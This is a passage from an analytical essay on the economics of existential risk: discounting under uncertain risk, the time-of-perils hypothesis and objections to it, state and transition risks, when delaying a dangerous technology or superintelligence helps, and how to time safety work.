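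This puzzle does not arise for extinction. The "discount factor" for a future century is the chance that humanity survives until then. If several levels of risk are possible, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances at each level, weighted by how likely each level is. This follows from the rules of probability, whatever date people use to measure value.

Here, Weitzman's shifting weights are also the probabilities that someone should give to each level of risk after humanity has survived for a certain time. The table starts with even odds that the risk per century is permanently either 20% or 0.1%.

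| Centuries survived | Chance that the risk is 20% | Expected risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 0.10% |

Humanity's chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about 18% on these assumptions. If every century carried the average starting risk of 10%, the chance would be about 1 in 10^46.

The argument works only if the uncertainty is about something that lasts. *The discount rate is not zero* treats the long-run rate of catastrophe as constant, calling it "an average of unknowable fluctuations". If each century's risk were drawn anew, with even odds of 20% and 0.1%, using the average would be correct, and humanity would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of surviving a hundred centuries. If the risk were drawn once and then stayed fixed, the chance would be 45%. Weitzman makes a related point about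 interest rates. Even if they always return to some average, nobody knows exactly what that average is, and this uncertainty does not cancel out over time.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the economist Talbot Page's remark that for a danger that may not exist at all, "there is only one 'trial'", because the hypothesis behind it is either true or false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger exists, and that if it does, it carries a 1% risk of extinction per century forever. Treating this as a known risk of 0.1% per century would give humanity a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand centuries. The real chance is 90%, because that is the chance that the danger doesn't exist. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* applied this reasoning to the possibility that someone is simulating our world and might switch it off.

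*The discount rate is not zero* argues that catastrophic risk will persist because old threats remain, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. It estimates humanity's remaining life expectancy at 8,200 years. In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, Shulman (2022) used Weitzman's result against the essay. He argued that if there is at least a 50% chance of reaching a lasting safe state, humanity's life expectancy is nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. The chance of failure divides the expected length of the future by a constant, such as two, instead of shrinking it further every century.

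If the risk later fell to Shulman's figure of one in a million per century, civilisation would then last a million centuries on average. A 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching that state would by itself add about 8,200 years to humanity's life expectancy. Good reasons for expecting the danger to persist are therefore not enough to support the essay's estimate, which requires near certainty that those reasons are right. Shulman considers that much confidence quite implausible.

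### What surviving would teach people

People can also start from complete ignorance about a constant risk and learn from how long humanity survives. Suppose every level of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. The chance of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − r)^n over all those levels:

∫ (1 − r)^n dr = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of dying out in century n, if humanity has survived until then, is

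1 − [1/(n + 1)] / [1/n] = 1/(n + 1).

The estimated risk is therefore one-half in the first century, one-third in the second and one-quarter in the third. This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a run of successes. The actual risk is constant in this model, but the estimate falls because a long run of survival makes the higher levels of risk less believable.

The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, even though humanity has an even chance of dying out in the first century and is certain to die out eventually. The average is infinite because extremely long futures, though unlikely, add so much to it. The sum grows so slowly that the first million centuries, or a hundred million years, contribute only 13.4 centuries.

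The rule's forecast depends heavily on when the count begins. If it begins with *Homo sapiens*, some 2,000 centuries ago, the risk for the next century is 0.05%. If it begins with the first atomic test, the risk is about 36%. The longer record is weak evidence about technologies that did not exist for most of it. With the shorter record, there is so little data that the answer depends mostly on the prior assumption about the risk.

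When risk is constant and every century has the same value v, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv at any level of risk r. Averaging over the possible levels of r still gives fv, so the reduction has finite value even if the expected future is infinite.

The result is different if the risk actually falls, from one-half to one-third to one-quarter and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving any given number of centuries is the same as before, but an action that removes a tenth of the first century's risk now raises the chance of reaching each later century by a tenth. Over the first million centuries the action is worth 1.3v instead of 0.1v, and its value keeps growing as the horizon lengthens. This extra value comes from the possibility that low risk will *follow* high risk, which is the time of perils hypothesis, and not from the possibility that risk was low all along.

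This qualifies another of Rendall's points in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Rendall argues that if both estimates are equally credible, the effective rate is much closer to Ng's. He is right about survival, because humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's, and the average of 5,500 years corresponds to about 0.018% a year. He adds that this makes dealing with any particular danger much more valuable, which is true if the size of that danger is known, because preventing it saves a longer future. But an action that removes a tenth of the total risk, whatever its size, is worth 0.1v at either rate.

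### A small chance that the danger will end

This reasoning might work even if the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely. Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, reducing existential risk has astronomical value even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version is true, in which the danger is very short and the later risk very low. The next table shows which assumptions matter. It assumes that the danger either ends after two centuries or never ends, that the risk during it is 20% per century, and that the action removes a tenth of this century's risk. In the last column, the value of each century grows cubically.

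| Chance that the danger ends | r_l = 0.1% | r_l = 0.002% | r_l = 1 in a million | r_l = 0.002%, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1v | 400v | 8,000v | 3 × 10^17 v |
| 1% | 0.26v | 8.1v | 160v | 6 × 10^15 v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10v | 0.11v | 0.26v | 6 × 10^12 v |
| 1 in a million | 0.10v | 0.10v | 0.12v | 6 × 10^11 v |

If centuries do not become more valuable, a one-in-a-million chance of safety adds almost nothing, even at Shulman's later risk. Thorstad's concession holds mainly for futures that keep growing for an extremely long time. But at a 1% chance of safety, a very low later risk is enough to make the action worth many centuries.

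The first of Thorstad's four replies to people who rely on small chances is that a small chance still lowers the expected value of improving the far future. Suppose the best way of doing that looks 10^15 times as good as the best way of helping people now. A credence of 10^−5 in the time of perils hypothesis reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the underlying moral theory and the possibility that the future will be bad may each remove another factor of ten. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this strategy "shedding zeroes". Enough objections can together eliminate longtermism's advantage even if no single one does.

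In this example the advantage is still 10^8 after all three deductions, so the outcome depends on how large the advantage was at the start. The deductions should be multiplied together only if they are separate. Someone who has already lowered the value of the future because people may never settle space should not lower it again because the population may stay small. The possibility of a bad future can also change the sign of the expected value. If good and bad futures are equally large, a 55% chance of a good one leaves a tenth of the value, while a 45% chance makes the expected value negative.

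His second reply is that the hypothesis can take two forms. Risk might fall ten-thousandfold within 200 years and never rise again, or it might fall but return to today's level every so often. Even if we were certain of the second form, the action might be worth little. If one century in every ten is dangerous, for ever, it is worth less than v. Thorstad thinks the permanent form is hard to defend without an appeal to superintelligent AI, because people will invent new weapons and some future leaders will be as reckless as today's. This is a good reason to ask advocates which form they mean. Still, if someone gives the hypothesis a 10% chance and the permanent form only a hundredth of that, the permanent form has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and it would still dominate the calculation in the longest futures.

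The third reply is that advocates must still show that the hypothesis deserves even the small probability that would be enough. Thorstad calls skipping this step the "nontrivial probability gambit". He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward is a reason to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that some other god might punish believers. Similarly, Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give that future a probability below 10^−100. He says that inventing an opposite future with equally high stakes would not be an adequate response to this scenario, because what matters is how plausible each future is.

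Finally, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis starts from a very low probability. If it is true, risk has recently risen, will soon fall almost to nothing and will then stay there forever. He thinks few quantities in nature behave that way, and without a supporting argument he would give the hypothesis less than a one-in-a-million chance. In the 2025 post he lists the claims behind the highest estimates: a risk of 10–20% this century, a rapid fall within a few centuries, a fall of four or five orders of magnitude, and no relapse for a million or a billion years. He does not find it obvious that these claims together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15.

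Needing several claims to be true makes a hypothesis less likely, but perhaps not by that much. People who already accept that the present risk is high have three claims left to assess. If each has a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three are true. To reach 10^−15, each would need a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The comparison with the time of carols is also strained, because most people want to avoid extinction and will try to, while almost nobody wants endless carols. The alternatives also require strong assumptions. If risk was low for most of history and is high now, the rival view is that it stays high until humanity dies out, however hard people try to reduce it.

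The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad accuses of using the gambit, replied beneath the post that his 1% figure was only an illustration. He argued that Thorstad cannot establish that reducing risk has low expected value by calling the evidence for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as he did in his earlier paper. Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad tries to meet that requirement by arguing from low starting probabilities. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how plausible the hypothesis is, which the formulas cannot settle. Rendall, who suggests 5% or 10%, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years.

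### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If we have a 5% or 10% credence that the danger will end, we don't need any unusual principle to take that possibility seriously. Problems arise when the value of possible futures grows faster than their probability shrinks. Each less likely future then adds more to the total expected value than the one before, so the most extreme possibility anyone can think of determines the answer.

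Uncertainty about the later risk, r_l, can make the expected length of the safe era infinite. Suppose r_l is somewhere between zero and 1%, with every value equally likely. It will almost certainly be above zero, and for any such value the safe era has a finite expected length, 1/r_l. But the average of 1/r_l over the whole range is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reports a similar result for climate change, where an infinitesimal probability of discount rates near zero can make the expected harm approach infinity.

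The value of the safe era depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If every value of r_l between one in a million and 1% is equally likely, the safe era is worth about 920v. Lowering the bottom of the range to one in a billion raises this only to about 1,600v. If every *order of magnitude* is equally likely instead, the same change raises the value from about 110,000v to 62 million v. Both assumptions look like reasonable ways to express ignorance, and nobody has evidence about risks of one in a billion per century for choosing between them.

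A finite universe would keep the total finite, since energy and matter would run out, but people can also be uncertain about whether the universe is finite. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the chance of creating infinite value in the far future is above zero, so long-term considerations far outweigh present ones if one accepts fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good is better than any certain, finite good. But the same reasoning applies to practically any action, including giving money to a health charity, because each has some tiny chance of leading to infinite value. If all of them have infinite expected value, the calculation can no longer show that reducing existential risk is better than the rest.

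Even with finite values, a very small credence in favourable figures can determine the result. Tarsney finds this in his model and calls such minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs "Pascalian".

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists proposals from the Marquis de Condorcet (around 10^−5), the mathematician Émile Borel (10^−6) and the philosopher Bradley Monton (5 × 10^−16). He also quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that such limits would rule out work on existential risk. They point out that people wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, and they think $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad replies that this chance becomes much smaller when multiplied by the probability that the time of perils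 hypothesis, the rest of the empirical picture and the moral theory are all correct.

Whether a project passes the test also depends on how people group their decisions. In Tarsney's cautious estimate, $1 million of research raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^−14. If there is only a 1% chance that a long, safe future follows, a donor who gives $1 million has a 2 × 10^−16 chance of bringing one about, which is below even Monton's threshold. A thousand such donors together have a 2 × 10^−13 chance, which is well above it. Under the same threshold, a group can therefore have reason to pursue a benefit that each donor, deciding alone, should ignore.

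Another response is to limit how much any future can count. If the limit is 1,000v, and the danger has a 1% chance of ending after two centuries, with a later risk of one in a million, the action is worth about 0.26v instead of 160v. Assuming a later risk far below 0.1% then adds little to the action's value, and the likelihood that the danger will end matters much more. However, someone who accepts this limit sees no benefit in extending a future from a thousand centuries to a million. The level of the limit is also hard to justify, and a limit of a trillion v would change only the cubic-growth column in the table above.

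Less obviously, risk aversion can raise the value of an action when the danger is certain to end and lower it when the danger probably won't. A risk-averse person gives the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose someone squares that chance, so that a 1% chance counts as 1 in 10,000, and treats the safe era as a single prize worth 999v. If the danger is certain to end after two centuries, the action raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. Ordinary expected value makes this worth 16v, but the risk-averse person values it at about 21v, because squaring gives extra weight to increases in a chance that is already high. If the danger has only a 1% chance of ending, the same action raises the chance of reaching safety from 0.64% to 0.656%. This is worth 0.16v in ordinary expected value, but only about 0.002v to the risk-averse person.

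Here the worst outcome is extinction. If the future could be worse than extinction, a risk-averse person would also give extra weight to that possibility, which could lead them to oppose the action. Thorstad doubts that risk aversion alone could cancel an advantage of fifteen orders of magnitude, so he treats it as another factor that reduces the advantage by some orders of magnitude.

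## Shortening the dangerous period or going through it more slowly

People can change how long the dangerous period lasts by developing technology faster or more slowly, though the calculations so far have treated its length only as something to estimate. Whether a shorter period is safer depends on whether the danger builds up over time or comes from taking particular steps.

### State risks and transition risks

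Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state risks, which add up over time, and transition risks, which people run only once. Bostrom called the second kind "step risks". The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid impacts as an example of a state risk. If people cannot deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a transition risk, such as the risk from the arrival of advanced AI, does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

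Suppose existential risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. If all of the early risk is state risk, ending the dangerous period one century sooner raises humanity's chance of surviving it from 33% to 41%. That is worth more than 80v, about ten times as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk. Now suppose the early risk comes instead from five inventions, each with a 20% chance of destroying humanity whenever people make it. Getting through all five in four centuries would bring safety sooner, but humanity's chance of surviving all five would still be 33%.

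The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made dangers make up most of the total and are often transition risks. But some human-made dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, are state risks. One technology can also create both kinds of risk. For example, a deadly new virus might escape during the first experiments with it, and once many people know how to make such viruses, the danger continues every year.

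### When another year of delay helps

State and transition risks pull in opposite directions when people can take a dangerous step that would end other dangers. Let h be the yearly background risk while they wait, and let q(T) be the chance that the step destroys humanity if they take it after T years of preparation. Humanity's chance of survival is then

S(T) = (1 − h)^T × (1 − q(T)).

Waiting one more year multiplies the first factor by 1 − h and replaces q(T) with q(T + 1). It improves the chance of survival if

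(1 − h) × (1 − q(T + 1)) > 1 − q(T),

which rearranges to

[q(T) − q(T + 1)] / [1 − q(T + 1)] > h.

If q changes little in a year, the denominator is close to 1 − q(T), so another year of delay helps as long as the yearly fall in q, divided by 1 − q, is greater than h. Binder (2021) derived the same rule in continuous time in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk is 10%, falling by half a percentage point a year. Waiting one year would raise the chance of surviving the transition from 90% to 90.5%. That gain justifies the delay unless the background risk is above 0.5/90.5, or 0.55%, a year (about 43% per century). At 0.1% a year, people should therefore wait. If the transition risk kept falling at the same rate, they should wait all twenty years until it reached zero. Humanity would then have a 98% chance of survival,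 compared with 90% if people made the transition at once.

Progress would probably slow down once people had taken the easiest precautions. Suppose preparation removes 5% of the remaining transition risk each year, so that the risk again falls by half a percentage point in the first year but more slowly after that. The best time to take the step is then after 32 years, when the transition risk is 1.9% and the overall chance of survival is 95%. Waiting only ten years achieves more than half of this improvement, with a 93% chance of survival.

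The next table gives the share of the transition risk that one year of delay must remove to be worthwhile.

| Transition risk now | Background risk 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The more dangerous the step is, the less a year of preparation has to achieve to justify the delay. If people would probably not survive the step anyway, a catastrophe during the delay takes away only a small chance of survival. The background risk h should include only dangers that the step would end, because a danger that will be just as great afterwards is no reason to hurry.

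In Binder's model, if preparation removes a constant fraction ρ of the transition risk q each year, the best time to act is when q has fallen to h/(h + ρ), where h is the annual background risk. If h is 0.1% and ρ is 10%, this threshold is about 1%. Binder also points out that if the background risk never falls to zero, people should eventually make the transition however dangerous it is, because otherwise they are certain to die out. This assumes that nothing else could end the background risk.

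A government that cares mainly about its own survival may be less patient. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a nuclear war will destroy it, then under Binder's formula it would accept a transition risk of 9%, about nine times the best level for humanity. Binder therefore worries that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, by making a dangerous system safe enough for such a government but not for humanity. In the model, however, the government would have used the system a few years later anyway, when the risk fell to 9%. The technique makes things worse only if something would have stopped the government in those years, such as a more careful developer making the transition first.

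### When faster growth lowers the risk

Binder's model concerns a single step, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens if technology as a whole develops faster. In the first model of their December 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If technological progress never brings that risk close to zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If progress does bring it close to zero, humanity still has to pass through each dangerous level, but faster progress shortens the time spent at each one. For example, a stretch of development with a risk of 0.2% a year carries a total risk of 9.5% if it lasts 50 years and 4.9% if it lasts 25.

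Faster growth brings forward dangerous years that would have come anyway, though it may look like a mistake to people living through them. Stopping growth is worse in this model, because the risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

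Their second model adds the mechanism from Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, in which richer societies spend more on safety. People who expect faster growth also have more to lose, so they adopt stricter safety policies even before they become richer. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all the remaining danger. A sudden ten-year leap in technology worldwide would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

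These results assume that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. In one example in the draft, where this assumption fails, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor that falls over time for reasons unrelated to technology, perhaps because political institutions mature. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k and the second factor is 1/(1 + t)^2, the risk adds up to a finite total when k is less than 1, so humanity has some chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up so that k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Faster growth, which helps when safety depends on technology and wealth, may therefore do harm when safety depends mainly on the passing of time.

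Suppose doubling the pace of technological development multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2^ζ. Development then takes half as long, so the total transition risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the pace makes no difference. The economist Chad Jones assumes this in his "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology carries the same risk no matter when people develop it. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the pace lowers the total risk by 29%, and if ζ is 1.5, it raises the total by 41%.

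ζ depends partly on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects people from leaks at any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If governments respond optimally, faster development can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1. With the simulation's other values, the limit on ζ rises to 5, at least once safety measures are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates how easily safety measures can be shared, and they offer this result only as an illustration.

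In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They also explain why the best rate may still have a limit, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth reduces state risk but adds transition risk.

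Suppose the next stretch of development carries 2% state risk and 8% transition risk at today's pace, and that doubling the pace halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk. Adding the two risks gives a total of roughly 10% at today's pace, 17% at twice that pace, 8% at half and 10% at a quarter. In this example, people should slow down, but not by too much, and stopping would eventually make a catastrophe certain.

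A commenter on the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument for speeding up may fail if the risk is low now but must rise to a very high peak before it falls. Staying where we are could then be safer than going over the peak. In the simulation, going over the peak carries a total risk of 35%. Staying at today's 0.1% a year would reach the same total in about 430 years, or about 4,300 years if today's risk is only 1% per century. Staying where we are therefore looks good to people who care mainly about the next few centuries, and worse to those who care about the very long run. A participant in the same discussion suggests that people might also lower the peak by spending more on safety while growth continues.

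Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies. In their second model, faster growth lowers the risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Slowing all technology could still lower the total state risk, but only if governments handled the danger very badly for a long time. The draft cites work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from the best possible. It is therefore hard to judge how useful general growth is without knowing how badly governments will act.

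### Pausing science for a year

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quantifies one version of this choice. His "time of perils" concerns only biology. It begins when small groups become able to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones, which he places around 2037 or 2038. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that some change, such as the arrival of transformative AI, will make past trends useless for predicting the future. In his main model, only such a change ends the time of perils, so it lasts 50 years on average.

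Clancy then imagines that all science stops for one year. People become healthier and richer more slowly, but the time of perils also begins a year later. The change that ends it is not delayed, because Clancy expects AI companies to make progress largely independently of universities. Humanity therefore lives through one fewer dangerous year.

Clancy takes his figures for the danger from a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated long-term risks. He uses answers from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 experts in biosecurity. The superforecasters' answers imply that engineered pandemics would raise each person's yearly risk of death by 0.0021%, and the experts' answers imply 0.0385%. If these pandemics could not end civilisation, continuing science would be worth the danger at any figure below about 0.13%,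 and both groups' figures are below that.

The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculates how valuable the future after the time of perils would have to be for a pause to break even. He measures that value in years of welfare for the 8 billion people alive today, and one v equals 100 such years. The lower figure in each row comes from his more realistic model of health, in which medical progress gradually slows.

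| Source of the forecasts | Yearly extinction risk in the time of perils | Value of the future at which a pause breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016%, or 1 in 625,000 | 18,967 to 90,964 years (190v to 910v) |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.02286%, or 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years (1v to 5v) |

The table's calculation uses the experts' figures, on which a pause gives humanity an extra 1 in 4,375 chance of reaching the later future. If that future is worth 95 years of the world's present welfare, the extra chance is worth about eight days of it. A year of science is worth roughly the same in the more realistic model.

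The experts' forecasts would justify a pause for almost any long future, but with the superforecasters' forecasts, the answer depends on the later risk, r_l. If each century is worth v, the later risk must be about 0.5% per century for the future to be worth 190v, and about 0.1% for it to be worth 910v. If incomes instead keep growing by 1% a year, Clancy finds that discounting future welfare by 0.05% a year makes the future worth about 19,000 years. That discount rate is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 5% per century. If the change that ends the time of perils might itself be a catastrophe, the future must be more valuable than these figures imply. For example, if only half of such changes turn out well, a good future must be worth twice as much.

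Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the yearly extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140, even though the two groups had read and discussed each other's arguments. The choice between these estimates therefore matters more than the difference between his two models of health. The experts' median is also uncertain because so few of them answered.

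A pause helps in this model because it delays the beginning of the danger without delaying the end. If people have already published the necessary discoveries, a pause won't delay the danger and will only lose the benefits of science. A pause also doesn't shorten the danger if ordinary science eventually ends it, because the beginning and the end then both come a year later.

Some evidence suggests that science could end the danger. Research funding tends to follow the number of deaths a disease causes, and it can change quickly in an emergency. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers concerned COVID-19. The tournament's forecasts also suggest that the danger may pass. Assuming that no transformative change comes first, Clancy calculates from the experts' forecasts that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of people is 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, but only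 0.13% in the following half-century. If biological research causes this fall, speeding up that research could shorten the dangerous period.

Research could also make each dangerous year safer without ending the danger. If bringing science forward by one year lengthens a 50-year dangerous period by a year, the risk in each year must fall by about 2% to offset the extra year. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary risks of death by 0.26%. If it reduced extinction risk at the same rate, it would offset about an eighth of the added risk.

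Pausing all science is a blunt way to delay one danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that encouraging vaccines while discouraging methods of engineering pathogens may lower risk more than changing the pace of all research. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could separate useful from harmful techniques for long, because the two are closely connected. Clancy quotes him and replies that even a few years of separation could be quite valuable if transformative AI may arrive soon.

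### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. Under his formula, that limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years.

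Waiting can be better than launching immediately if the AI becomes safer in the meantime. The best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or if safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly but still enough to be worth waiting for. Giving less weight to years of life in the distant future makes waiting more attractive, while expecting a better life after superintelligence usually makes it less attractive.

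The rule for delay gives very different results depending on whose survival people want to protect. For people alive today, the background risk h is each person's yearly risk of dying from any cause that superintelligence could prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 0.8% of the world's population a year. Bostrom's model uses a constant risk of 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. For the survival of humanity, h is much smaller. Clancy uses Ord's estimates to derive an extinction risk of about 0.08% a year from causes other than AI.

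Suppose the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity is 10%, the figure Clancy takes from Ord. A year of delay must reduce this risk by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points to lengthen the lives of people alive today, but by only 0.07 points to improve humanity's chance of survival. Two people who agree that safety research lowers the risk by half a point a year could therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they prioritize different goals.

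When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but had left this for future work "which might never get done". In a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, someone who appears to be Bostrom told a reader that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. The paper's short delays therefore don't show how long humanity should wait to protect its long-term survival.

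Bostrom's paper responds partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. If that risk were 99%, a year of delay would improve humanity's chance of survival even if it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Their estimate would justify a very long ban as long as people made some progress during it. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

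In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, which might give people "an extra year or two". With a background risk of 0.08% a year, a two-year delay would need to reduce a 10% risk from AI by only about 0.14 percentage points to improve humanity's chance of survival. To benefit people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the risk by between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

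The delay must also apply to whoever would launch superintelligence first. Suppose a careful developer could launch it now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or in two years with a 9% risk, while a careless rival would launch it with a 20% risk. With the same background risk of 0.08% a year, waiting makes humanity safer only if the rival has less than about an 8% chance of launching first. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

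A pause may also achieve more at some times than at others. For many values of the inputs, Bostrom favours developing the necessary abilities quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying the system. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises this as slowing down "at the very end of the exponential" and notes that it is risky. Under the rule for delay, people should wait when the transition risk is falling fastest. That may well be when researchers have a nearly finished system to test, but by then developers must be able to control it, and rivals may be close behind.

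## When to do the work

People who want to make a dangerous technology safer have to decide how to use the years before it arrives. They may work on the wrong problem if they start decades ahead, or fail to finish if they start too late. Donors face a similar choice between giving now and investing their money to give more later.

### What to do first

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, Ord described five effects that make an hour of work on existential risk worth more at some dates than at others. Only one, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant threats poorly, so they often prepare for the wrong one. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that regulation would have helped more,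 or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could not have known this when she started, but waiting would have made her less dependent on luck.

The other effects favour starting sooner. Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and earlier corrections save more effort. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, better management or political influence, which people can use for longer if they make them early. Growth increases the labour available later. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could plausibly yield a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Serial depth matters when research has to happen one stage after another, because adding people later cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of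 this effect, since examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concludes that people should first build up resources with many uses, such as money, influence and supporters, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thinks such research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

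These estimates assume a distant danger. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years to prepare. Suppose an hour of research done 25 years ahead is worth a tenth of an hour done just before the danger, and that this value rises by a constant percentage each year in between. Suppose also that an hour of recruitment brings in one hour of labour, which then grows by 10% a year. Recruitment is then worth about 108 times as much as research 25 years ahead, but about two and a half times as much five years ahead, when a small difference in talent could make research the better choice.

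Ord allows for some early research even when the danger is distant. This research can show which threats are real, give a new field academic credibility and help a movement raise money. One reader added that a group that only talks about doing research will attract people who like talking about it.

The argument fits transition risks best, because people can prepare at any time before the transition. A state risk such as an asteroid impact is already present, so each year of delay leaves people unprotected for another year. Some dangers also need different preparations depending on when they occur. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change. If it causes a disaster within the next decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen climate feedback rather than gradual warming from industry.

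### Preparing for early or late AI

Ord says little in his article about what to do if nobody knows when the danger will come. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty is a reason to do more direct research soon. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes early, whereas many others will have had time to help with one that comes late.

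He compared research that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years, by 2035, with research that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. His first model assumes that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. In the model, the work could take anything from a hundred to a million researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Each tenfold increase in work within that range then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The chance rises with the logarithm of the total work, W, so the value of an extra year of work is proportional to 1/W. With 1,000 researcher-years in total, one more adds about 0.011 percentage points, and with 10,000 it adds a tenth of that.

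Let p be the probability of each case, and let n be the relevance of today's research to it. With E for early and L for late, the value of an extra year of work on early AI, divided by its value on late AI, is

(p_E/p_L) × (n_E/n_L) × (W_L/W_E).

W is all the work that people will have done by the deadline, including work they haven't started yet. One reader of Ord's article suggested that people who start sooner achieve more because they do a larger share of the total. Another replied that they just take the easiest tasks and leave harder ones for everyone else. The second reader is right in this model. Work on early AI is valuable because people will do less of it in total, and it doesn't matter who goes first.

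Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also asked how much work people had already done on each problem, for use in his second model.

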